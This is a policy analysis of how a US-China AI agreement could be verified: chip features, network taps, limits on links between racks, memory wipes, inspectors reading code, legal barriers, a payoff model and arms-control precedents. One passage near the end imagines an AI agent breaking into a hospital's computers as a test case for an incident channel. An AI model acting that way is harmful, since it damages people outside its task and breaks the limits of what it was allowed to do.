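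### Features built into new chips

Some of the features needed for hardware-based verification are already on sale. Secure boot prevents a chip from starting system software that lacks an approved signature, and trusted execution environments let a chip prove which program it is running. Baker and colleagues describe how AI chips could use such features to log traces of their work for confidential analysis. In July 2025, they thought this method could eventually leave the smallest margin of error but faced unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, such as suppliers that one side doesn't trust. For example, engineers need a way to scan a finished chip and confirm that its layout matches the published design.

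A chip could also help prove its location. Servers in known places send it a message, the chip signs a reply with a private key, and the servers time the round trip. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond and nothing travels faster, so a chip that answers within 4 milliseconds can be at most 600 kilometres away. However, anyone who extracts the key can make another machine answer in the chip's place. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that location checks would probably need better protection against tampering, but that inspectors could start counting chips in person immediately. In June 2025 the UN Scientific Advisory Board was more optimistic, listing the location of computing resources among the things verifiers could check then or in the near future.

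A change to a chip's hardware generally takes more than two years to reach customers. Nvidia's Rubin chips arrived in 2026 and their successor, Feynman, is due in 2028, so Feynman is about the earliest Nvidia design that could contain a new verification circuit. Engineers can write new firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, in a month or two, but the chip's owner can tamper with firmware more easily than with hardware.

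Even after the launch, many chips in use would be older ones. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year, those without the new circuit would make up half of it after one year and an eighth after three. An agreement that restricted chip production would slow this replacement.

### A guard beside the chip

Engineers could add a small secure processor beside AI chips that already exist, an approach called FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee). The processor and chip could, for instance, sit inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if somebody breaks in. The processor can save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared job, or decide which other chips this one may exchange data with. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

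Almost two years have passed since then, but the estimate is measured from the start of serious work, and Scher and Thiergart warned that governments would have to start early. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues still described technical, logistical and security problems, and noted that the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip.

Installing the guards would also take time. If the world's 22 million H100-equivalents were all H100s in servers of eight, there would be 2.75 million servers. At two hours per server, the work would take 5.5 million hours, or a year for about 3,000 technicians. Both governments would have to trust or monitor those technicians.

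### Network taps

Taps, which record or fingerprint the data in a cluster's cables, are closer to use. The *system overview*, Cankaya's 2026 draft, calls for a system that governments could deploy in "weeks or months, not years". Nobody has yet shown that this design target is achievable. Most of the parts are on sale, but Cankaya knows of no commercial product that hashes traffic at full speed with electronics simple enough for the purpose. The small trusted computers that supervise re-runs may also need custom electronics. The gateway specified in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) is still a schematic design.

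The easiest cable to tap is the one between a data centre and the outside world. Cankaya estimated in April 2026 that taps there would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's cost, or under $30,000 for a $300 million data centre. Cables inside the data centre carry much more data, and he expects tapping them to require a gradual build-up.

Companies are now building prototypes of hardware-based verification. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, which followed an appeal by AI company staff in July 2026, describes the engineering firm's pilot, which combines taps with re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing is testing verification equipment on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded red team tries to defeat the equipment, controls the test plan, and publishes failures as well as successes. Lucid Computing's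 *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out 18 months of work, whose targets include detecting moved chips and excessive network traffic. Governments that want evidence of how the equipment performs against determined attackers will have to wait for such results.

### Limits on the links between racks

Inspectors can restrict a cluster without knowing which program it runs. The network that links racks during training carries about 400 gigabytes a second, far more than a rack needs to answer text requests. Technicians could therefore unplug the fast cables and limit the speed of the others. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it, and think this would need only minor changes to existing technology.

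Suppose the limit is 10 megabytes a second and the model has a trillion weights. One update to every weight, at one byte each, would need

10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 10⁵ seconds,

or about 28 hours, to leave the rack. The original network could carry it in 2.5 seconds. If a training run needed 10,000 such updates, sending them one after another would take about 32 years.

The limit could be stricter for clusters that handle only text. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, using figures from late 2025, spreads Google's traffic of 480 trillion tokens a month over 30,000 racks. Each rack then handles about 6,000 tokens, or roughly 20 kilobytes, a second. The paper therefore suggests a limit of 100 kilobytes a second, at which the trillion-weight update would take almost four months. But a limit that low would rule out video, and perhaps AI agents that work by watching a screen.

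Low-communication training weakens all these limits. Each rack trains its own copy of the model, and the racks only occasionally compress and combine their updates. At 10 megabytes a second, compressing the updates a hundredfold would cut each exchange from 28 hours to 17 minutes, so racks that combined updates every few hours would lose little time. At 100 kilobytes a second, even the compressed exchange would take 28 hours. The published runs of this kind are far smaller than frontier training runs, so the slowdown for a frontier model is uncertain.

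Reinforcement learning is harder to prevent, because much of it is inference, which the restricted racks can still do, and a government could do the rest on hidden chips. The analysis concludes that current prototypes for checking inference would probably be ineffective against this, but that stricter measures could probably delay training by at least a year. Verifiers might account for more than 95 per cent of the servers' computing or memory, keep hidden data below 0.01 per cent of outgoing traffic, or wipe the memory every few minutes. In a later note, the analysis's author called the first two measures probably workable. The author was much less confident about an agreement that began when AI systems could already invent new training methods quickly.

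### Wiping the memory

A memory wipe erases any training progress that a rack has secretly accumulated. The verifier sends a short random seed, and the server must fill its memory with numbers calculated from the seed. The verifier then requests the numbers at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a design in which a server would need at least 65,536 calculations to recover a deleted number, but its processor can do only about 41,000 in the time allowed. A server that keeps answering correctly must therefore have the numbers in its memory, which leaves almost no room for anything else.

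Amodo Design's engineers filled a single 1-terabyte drive in about 1 hour 35 minutes and calculated that a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage could take over 24 hours. Writing to several drives at once might be faster. Later accounts of this work say that wiping a rack took 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped, but the engineers did not time a rack. The corrected post also forecasts that a stripped-down operating system would leave less than one gibibyte (slightly more than a gigabyte) that could not be wiped. In a trial on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny, cheap computer, the engineers wiped about 95 per cent of the working memory.

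The wipe would be much quicker if the disks stayed outside the rack. Amodo Design estimates 43 minutes for one GB200 tray, scaling up from tests on smaller hardware. One such wipe a day would take up 3 per cent of the rack's working time. But at 10 megabytes a second, the rack could take in about 840 gigabytes between wipes, most of a trillion-weight update. The stricter measure requires a wipe every few minutes, which is impossible when each wipe takes 43 minutes.

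The amount of memory left over also matters. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* calculates that more than 99.99 per cent of a rack's memory must be cleared, because a small model could survive if more were left. For a rack with 19.2 terabytes of chip memory, the limit is less than 2 gigabytes. This would allow one gibibyte for the whole rack, but not one for each of 18 trays.

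| Method | Latest stated readiness | Main thing still missing |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip features | Some versions on sale, with unsolved problems (Baker and colleagues, July 2025) | Chips that both governments trust |
| FlexHEG | Under two years to design and test one version (Scher and Thiergart, November 2024) | A proven device and its installation |
| Network taps | Weeks or months, as a design target (*system overview*, 2026) | Results from determined attackers |
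| Link limits | Possible with a year's lead time (*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*) | A remedy for low-communication training |
| Memory wiping | 43 minutes a tray without disks, by calculation (Amodo Design) | A test on a full rack |

Few people are working on these problems. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that about 40 people attended the first workshop of its kind on verifying AI treaties, and that the field lacks talent and money. The participants found essentially no community in China working on treaty verification, although Chinese engineers would have to examine any device before Beijing accepted it. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that many essential systems don't exist yet, even according to Plan A's own assessment.

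### What code access can already use

Companies already keep the repositories, job records and logs that inspectors would read. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit independent evaluators. METR had employee-like access at Anthropic within about a month, though Anthropic itself had chosen METR.

A first team of treaty inspectors could be small. In the earlier example of a 10,000-chip cluster, at most 144 jobs a month can use 50,000 chip-hours or more. If each job takes six hours to review, eight inspectors could read the code for all of them. The inspectorate could therefore start looking for big training runs long before it had recruited the 75 people it would need for a full inspection of the company.

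The European Union already has the legal power to demand access to source code. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check whether the company complies with the Act when its documents don't settle the question. The Commission may appoint independent experts and may request access to the model through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It must give its reasons and a deadline, and it can fine a company that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

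The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began only on 2 August 2026, too recently to show how a request for source code would work. They also cover less than a treaty would need. The Act applies to American and Chinese companies that offer models in Europe, but it exempts research on models before their release and systems used only for military purposes. Article 92 covers evaluations of a particular model, so it doesn't let officials review everything that ran on a cluster.

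*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes the FRONTIER Act, a US bill introduced in July 2026. It would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Officials could use these reports to decide where to look, but they would need another law to inspect the code.

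### Laws that would slow it down

American export rules treat showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. Showing code to a Chinese inspector in San Francisco could count as an export to China. Not all training code needs a licence, but files about the design of advanced chips might, so somebody would have to identify which files do. The government could write an exception for treaty inspectors, as it has for nuclear safeguards and inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

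China has similar obstacles. Its Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. An engineer who answered an inspector's question could be at risk under state-secrets and counter-espionage laws, especially if officials later classified the answer. An agreement would need to include written protection for the engineers as well as permission for the visit.

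A dispute over company audits shows that Beijing can move quickly once it has agreed to inspections. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities restricted American inspections of the firms that audit Chinese companies listed in New York, partly on secrecy grounds. The two countries signed an agreement in August 2022, after Congress threatened to remove the companies from American stock exchanges. More than 30 American inspectors then worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks, and in December their agency announced it had obtained complete access for the first time. But audit papers reveal much less about a country's future power than an AI company's code does.

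Some trade agreements also protect source code. Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, forbids governments from demanding source code as a condition for importing, selling or using another member's software. Article 14.17 of the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, has a similar rule, but it covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. Neither rule applies between the United States and China, because China belongs to neither agreement and the United States isn't in the CPTPP. The USMCA rule could matter if American companies trained models in Canada or Mexico.

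Even there, the clause probably wouldn't block inspections. A company doesn't usually sell its training program, so inspectors could ask to see it without making access a condition of any sale. The USMCA also lets a regulatory body require source code for a specific investigation or inspection, with safeguards against disclosure. A lawyer might argue that an international inspectorate isn't a regulatory body of a member state, or that reading code every week isn't a specific inspection. Negotiators could settle both points with a sentence in the new agreement.

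Companies would have a stronger objection under trade-secret law. In 1984 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* that a trade secret can be property, which the government may not take without compensation. A court might allow the inspections but order the government to compensate the companies. If a year's lead in methods is worth $30 billion, as estimated earlier, that compensation could far exceed the inspectors' salaries.

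Recruiting and vetting inspectors could also delay a full inspectorate, since an American top-secret clearance alone often takes more than six months.

Some past treaties led to inspections much sooner than others. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of missiles, in December 1987, and inspections began seven months later, in July 1988. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress didn't pass the implementing law until October 1998, and inspectors didn't visit private American chemical plants until May 2000. The missile inspections mostly took place at military sites, while the chemical inspections involved private companies with trade secrets, as AI inspections would. AI inspections could therefore begin in about seven months if both governments treat the treaty as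 urgent, but they could take three years if the governments wait until after ratification to pass the necessary laws.

### Does it really need no new technology?

AI Frontiers claims that human auditors could verify detailed restrictions "without needing a single new invention". This is true of reading code, questioning engineers and comparing a configuration with the scheduler's record. The claim is less convincing for proving which code ran, because the company under inspection supplies all of those records.

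Inspectors could begin with existing tools. An AI company would file hashes of its code in advance, and inspectors would watch some of the launches, rebuild the programs and re-run segments of the training on the company's machines. Companies would have to change how they work, which took Huawei about a decade, but AI companies that already use deterministic software would have less to change.

Inspectors would still depend on equipment the company owns. If they watch a launch on the company's screen, they can't see what the chips are doing, and a government could tamper with the software that produces the display. A careless or half-hearted cheat would struggle to keep the code, logs, checkpoints and staff interviews consistent for months, but a state that prepared false records carefully might manage it. To catch that state, the verifier needs evidence from equipment it controls, such as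 a network tap.

Taps and link limits also require a visit to the data centre. The *system overview* assumes continuous physical monitoring, with cameras, sensors or guards, because no seal or tamper-proof case can yet be trusted alone against a capable government. Both approaches therefore need permission to enter the building, and negotiators could make one request to cover both. On a cluster that only answers users' requests, link limits might start as soon as code access. On clusters that train models, code access can start much earlier than any device that could tell permitted training from forbidden training.

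### Access first, devices later

AI Frontiers proposes starting with inspectors and using the time gained to develop better tools. It expects that joint inspection alone could support many years of delay.

In the first months, small teams would read the code of the largest training jobs while other inspectors counted chips. Technicians could cut the fast links on inference clusters and install taps on the data centres' outside cables. A comment in the discussion of the *system overview* recommends starting with checks on inference and relying on audits of finished models until checks on training are ready.

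After a year or two, taps and closed evaluation rooms might be reliable enough to take over the routine checks. Inspectors could then stop reading code on inference clusters, and read training code only when the software flagged a job. Some inspectors would remain to guard the equipment, but they wouldn't need accounts on the company's computers. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that two years of preparation might also be enough for more general security features on chips.

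The parties would need a test for each reduction in access. A red team could hide 300 forbidden jobs among ordinary ones. If the devices found all 300, the parties could be 95 per cent confident that the devices would miss fewer than 1 per cent of jobs like those. The result would be weak evidence that the devices could catch a trick the red team hadn't thought of, so inspectors might still read a small random sample of jobs.

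The greater risk is that broad access never ends. The verifier decides whether to trust the new devices, and it has a reason to keep finding faults in them if its inspectors are learning useful methods. Honest doubts could also prolong access, since a red team will nearly always find something wrong.

Negotiators could make broad code access expire on a fixed date unless both governments renewed it. But a host that wanted to cheat could then delay the verification devices until that date and escape both kinds of inspection. To prevent this, the agreement could require any cluster without working devices to stay open to inspectors or shut down. It could also have a neutral panel test the devices, so that neither side could declare on its own that they had failed.

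The INF Treaty is a precedent for inspections that end on schedule. It allowed them for 13 years, and they stopped in 2001. But the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed the last of the banned missiles ten years earlier, whereas AI companies would still be training new models when the inspectors' access expired.

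## Would the United States and China agree to it?

No government is known to have proposed that foreign inspectors read the code of its AI companies. American and Chinese leaders now discuss AI risks at their summits but have agreed on much smaller steps. Whether they would go further depends largely on what each expects to happen without an agreement.

### What each side could gain

Suppose each country would lose 100 units, on an invented scale, in a disaster such as losing control of a powerful AI system. If both race, the chance of a disaster is 20 per cent, and an agreement with mutual code access cuts it to 5 per cent. The leader gains 10 from its head start and the follower loses 10. The agreement halves the head start, because inspectors learn some of the leader's methods, and each side also loses 2 from the inspections.

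The leader's payoff is 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −10 if it races and 5 − 0.05 × 100 − 2 = −2 under the agreement. The agreement also raises the follower's payoff, from −30 to −12.

| Outcome | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both race, brief lead | −10 | −30 |
| Mutual access, brief lead | −2 | −12 |
| Mutual access, but the follower cheats in secret and overtakes | −22 | −2 |
| Both race, permanent lead | 40 | −80 |
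| Mutual access, permanent lead | 23 | −37 |

For the leader, mutual access beats racing when

reduction in danger × cost of a disaster > value of the lost lead + cost of inspections.

In the example, the comparison is 15 against 7. A leader that put the danger from racing at only 10 per cent would get 5 against 7 and refuse, so the decision depends heavily on its estimate of the risk of disaster.

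In the last two rows, the lead is worth 60 instead of 10. That might be realistic if AI systems soon began to improve themselves and nobody could catch up with the first country to have such systems. The leader then does better by racing, even with the same 20 per cent chance of disaster. It should refuse the agreement if it thinks its lead has more than a 32 per cent chance of being permanent. The follower wants the agreement even more than before, but it would have to offer something else worth at least 17 to the leader, such as minerals or trade concessions.

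But China may not expect to remain the follower. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reported. A follower that was sure of overtaking the leader would expect 10 − 20 = −10 from racing, slightly better than the −12 it would get from the agreement. Both countries will refuse the agreement if each expects to finish first, even though only one can.

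The leader also has to consider cheating. In the third row, the follower overtakes it through a secret project, and the chance of disaster is 10 per cent. The leader should sign only if it thinks the chance of being overtaken this way is below 40 per cent. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), who oppose AI arms control, think the chance is far higher. They argue that Beijing wants such agreements because it intends to cheat, while the rule of law would make American companies obey. One of their comparisons is with Germany after the Treaty of Versailles. Germany had Allied inspectors until 1927 and evaded them partly by secretly training pilots in the Soviet Union. This is a good reason to doubt inspections that cover only declared sites, but a weaker argument against code access as such, because a country that expects its rival to cheat needs inspectors more than one that trusts its rival.

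### From test sites to missile factories

The United States and the Soviet Union spent years arguing about how many inspections a ban on all nuclear tests would require. Seismometers couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering three visits a year and the United States was asking for seven.

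Both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not technical calculations, according to Daley's August 2026 article in War on the Rocks. Inspections also gave the other side a chance to spy, and the two governments disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. They eventually banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where they went on to carry out more than 1,000 tests between them.

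Something similar could happen with AI. Governments might agree to limit large data centres, which satellites can see, but not research methods, which only intrusive inspections could check. Companies would then have a reason to put more effort into methods.

The Soviet Union accepted far more intrusive inspections in the 1987 INF Treaty. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* recounts that thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. Under START, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, inspectors could look at the front of a missile and count its warheads, though the host could keep the warheads under covers.

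So two hostile governments can let each other's officials into very secret places. But the change took 24 years, and it came after Mikhail Gorbachev decided he wanted better relations with the West. The inspectors also had only narrow questions to answer. An inspector counting warheads on a missile that can carry up to ten will report one of eleven numbers, less than four bits of information. The four-page description of a training method in the earlier example is 80,000 bits. A warhead count doesn't help anyone build a better missile, but an engineer who reads a new training method can use it the same week.

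Missile factories also made only a few kinds of product, and inspectors knew which ones the treaty banned, whereas a cluster of AI chips can train a medical model one day and a cyberweapon the next. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that inspectors would have to assess whether a capability is dangerous, which some earlier inspection procedures did not require. They add that the procedures of the Chemical Weapons Convention have largely stayed the same since 1997, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Negotiators would therefore have to keep reopening the inspection rules, and each time either side could ask for more access or offer less.

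### Who should read the code?

*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, compares who does the inspecting in 99 arrangements for checking compliance, taken from Uppsala University's database of arms-control agreements made between 1959 and 2015. In agreements between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 arrangements. In agreements with more members, the parties inspected each other in 53 per cent of arrangements, a body created by the treaty inspected in 26 per cent, and an existing outside body inspected in 21 per cent.

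Going by this record, an agreement between the United States and China would use American and Chinese inspectors, as the proposal for whole-lab inspection does. But the figures only record what governments chose, and many of the choices come from a few Soviet-American treaties about missiles. Those governments wanted to count the missiles themselves, and the counting revealed little else. A country opening its AI research to inspection has a much stronger reason to prefer neutral inspectors over a rival's, especially after American intelligence used the UN inspections in Iraq to spy.

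Separate bodies are also more likely to do the inspecting when there is suspicion. They handle only 21 per cent of all the arrangements in the database, but 9 of the 13 that cover challenge inspections. Chennery and colleagues also found that such bodies tend to have access to wider areas, while countries inspecting each other focus on examining particular items in depth.

An AI agreement could divide the work along similar lines. American and Chinese officials would count chips and guard the monitoring equipment, as they would count missiles, and a neutral team would read code when something looked wrong. Paying that team might be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million. The two governments could pay inspectors more, but inspectors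 paid by them might seem less neutral.

Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral arrangements in which governments oversee laboratories, while other countries prepare an international inspectorate. A two-country agreement would be quicker to negotiate, but disputes would have no judge that both sides accept.

### Does more assurance create new demands?

Daley warns that the usual problems of verification would make one another worse in AI. Access exposes secrets. If the host limits access, some uncertainty remains, and politicians who dislike the agreement can use that uncertainty to demand more inspections. Better AI tools for analysing the evidence don't solve the problem, because they will find more secrets as well as more violations.

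The sampling example from the 10,000-chip cluster shows how this could happen. Inspectors who opened 2,000 jobs at random had a 56 per cent chance of catching the company. If a parliament insisted on a 90 per cent chance, inspectors would have to open about 5,400 jobs, and a 99 per cent chance would require about 10,300. At 99 per cent, the host would expose about five times as many jobs as in the original example, and a critic could still point to the 1 per cent chance that inspectors would miss the company.

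Daley borrows a comparison between missile silos and fermenters from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and look like nothing else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may hold commercial secrets unrelated to any weapon. AI clusters partly resemble both, since big ones are easy to find but forbidden and permitted work happens on the same chips. Daley therefore wants monitoring to be "filterable", meaning that the inspected country should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, and to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else. He adds that whether this can work against a hostile state remains conjecture.

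Supporters of code access could reply that the designs for protecting secrets make it possible to gain more assurance without exposing as much code. If a closed evaluation room screens every job and releases only an answer, the chance of detecting a violation can rise even as people read fewer files. This argument is good for rules that software can check, but much less convincing for a ban on new training methods.

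Another reply is that politicians don't always demand certainty. In 1988, when the US Senate considered the INF Treaty, Reagan's adviser Paul Nitze defended a standard known as "effective verification". Inspections had to catch any militarily important violation early enough for the United States to respond, but they didn't have to catch every violation. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5. An AI agreement could use the same standard, although it might be harder to meet, because a small round of post-training might matter a great deal and take only a few hours. Reagan was also a popular conservative president, and his support for the treaty may have mattered more to the vote than the standard did.

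Whole-lab inspection would partly avoid escalating demands for access, because inspectors would have broad access from the start and critics would have little more to ask for. But the host would immediately expose nearly all the secrets it stood to lose, so the country leading in AI would probably find the agreement much harder to sign.

### Where governments and companies stand

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to *MAD problem*, an article on the two countries' AI diplomacy, Washington sent security officials and technical experts, while Beijing sent political officials who refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its controls on chip exports. Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next American president.

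Talks resumed in 2026. At a September summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House expected the two sides to meet for the dialogue by November (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that the two countries also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

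Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Officials scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, but neither side appears to have published a result. None of the publicly reported agreements provides for inspectors or access to code.

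Both governments have also taken positions that would make code access difficult. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Both statements suggest that Washington would see sharing methods as a serious loss.

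China says it wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, and Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should cooperate to keep AI under human control. But *MAD problem* describes Chinese fears that sharing safety data is a trick to take China's secrets, and cites Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, who says Chinese strategists generally distrust agreements with a technologically superior power. The payoff example shows only part of China's reasoning. The country that is behind gains from learning the leader's methods, but it may expect the leader to write the rules and use the inspections to keep it behind.

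Arguments over chips have reinforced those suspicions. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry said the rules broke the two leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The article cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that China would have rented nearly a third of its advanced computing abroad by the end of 2027. An agreement would need a chip registry alongside code access, and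 a country that regards chip tracking as a weapon will be slow to accept one.

American companies have moved a little further towards accepting inspection, but only by inspectors they choose. AI company staff issued their appeal in July 2026, and in September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit independent evaluators. On 29 September six companies joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which states that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies complained that nothing in the one-page document legally requires the signers to change anything. The companies are still a long way from admitting Chinese officials, since the accord doesn't even bind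 them to an audit at home.

### Why many experts expect no treaty

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose company Gladstone AI wrote a report on AI risk for the US government, interviewed arms-control negotiators and concluded that a US-China AI treaty won't happen if things continue as they are. Jeremie Harris told the podcast host Shapira that the Senate would have to ratify a treaty, which he considers a "non-starter", and that nobody yet has the technology to verify confidently that China has stopped. He expects a deadly AI accident to get Trump and Xi to negotiate.

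The US Senate is an obstacle because a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. A president can make some agreements without the Senate, as Barack Obama did with Iran in 2015, but Donald Trump abandoned that one three years later. If the Chinese government opened its companies' code in return for a president's promise, it would know that the next president could quickly withdraw that promise. Inspectors would need the missing technology more to prove which code ran than to read the code.

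Other observers also expect modest results. The historian Ferguson (2026) wrote in June that there was "little sign" of an AI arms-control agreement between the two countries. McGuire thought the September summit might already have produced nearly as much as the relationship would allow.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that in both governments, the people who know how to test advanced models have little authority, and the agencies with authority lack the expertise. The main American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), relies on voluntary arrangements with companies and can't stop them from releasing a model. Neither government could staff a large programme of code inspections now, even if both leaders ordered one. According to the paper, one or two years of work would probably produce technical exchanges and narrow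 confidence-building measures instead of a single treaty.

A serious accident could change these forecasts, as the Harrises expect. In the payoff example, a leader that raises its estimate of the danger from 10 to 20 per cent switches from refusing inspections to accepting them. But it would then want them to start within weeks, so the arrangements would have to exist already.

### If one side refuses or leaves

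A refusal doesn't prove that a country is cheating, because an honest host might also want to protect a secret. Suppose the other side starts with a 10 per cent suspicion, and that cheats refuse a particular inspection 80 per cent of the time and honest hosts 20 per cent. After one refusal, the chance that the host is cheating is

0.1 × 0.8 ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 31 per cent.

That justifies more questions, but probably not ending the agreement. Under Daley's outline, the parties would decide beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. If the host refused an inspection, the agreement might require it to answer the inspectors' question another way within two days or switch the cluster off.

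Accusing a powerful country is politically risky, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that governments historically haven't requested challenge inspections when a great power protects the violator. In this case the suspect would itself be a great power. The researchers propose automatic triggers, so that an unexplained reading starts an inspection without any government having to accuse another. This would help with declared clusters, though a government could still refuse to let the inspectors in.

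New START, the last nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, shows how inspectors can lose access. The two countries paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads. Each could still watch the other's missile bases by satellite, but a country that lost access to code would have no similar substitute for inspections.

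AI also leaves less time to react. The INF Treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal. The training run in the earlier example takes 17 days on 10,000 chips, so a country could complete ten in a row during such a notice period. Inspectors would have to stay until the notice expired, and the other side would need a response it could carry out in days, such as stopping chip deliveries. But it couldn't take back the methods the departing country's inspectors had already learned. This is a reason to open the code in stages, so that neither side gives up several years of secrets before it has seen how the other behaves.

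### What a first exchange could look like

Scientists ran trials of nuclear test monitoring before their governments had a working agreement. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismic stations near the main Soviet test site. In 1988 the two governments let each other's experts measure one nuclear explosion in Nevada and one in Kazakhstan. In 1990 they ratified a treaty, signed in 1974, that limited the size of underground tests.

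The incident channel offers a small first step for AI. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Chinese experts could read the agent's logs in a secure room, and American experts would have the same right in the opposite case. They would see only a few files about one event, and both sides would want to know what had happened. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how it protects sensitive information, and that it would probably need dedicated technical staff. Those staff could also run the log exchange.

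In a fuller trial, each country could choose one finished training run, at least two years old, and open its code, configuration and logs to eight inspectors from the other country for a month. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so neither side would learn much from two-year-old methods. The American team might come from CAISI and the Chinese team from CnAISDA, a network of Chinese AI safety institutions. Both visits would begin on the same day, and either country could end both at any time.

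Each host would hide 30 mock violations among the records, such as a job with a false label or a second run that continued from the first one's weights. If the inspectors found 24, the estimated detection rate would be 80 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 61 to 92 per cent. The trial would also provide the first measurements of how long a review takes and how often inspectors raise false alarms. Each government could first test for leaks by paying some of its own engineers to try to smuggle a made-up training method out of the reading room.

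If that went well, the two countries could each move to one small working cluster, with network taps on the outside cables and inspectors present when jobs start. This would put current secrets at risk for the first time, so negotiators might begin with clusters that only answer users' requests. Either government could pass all these trials and still cheat somewhere else, because it would have chosen the sites itself.
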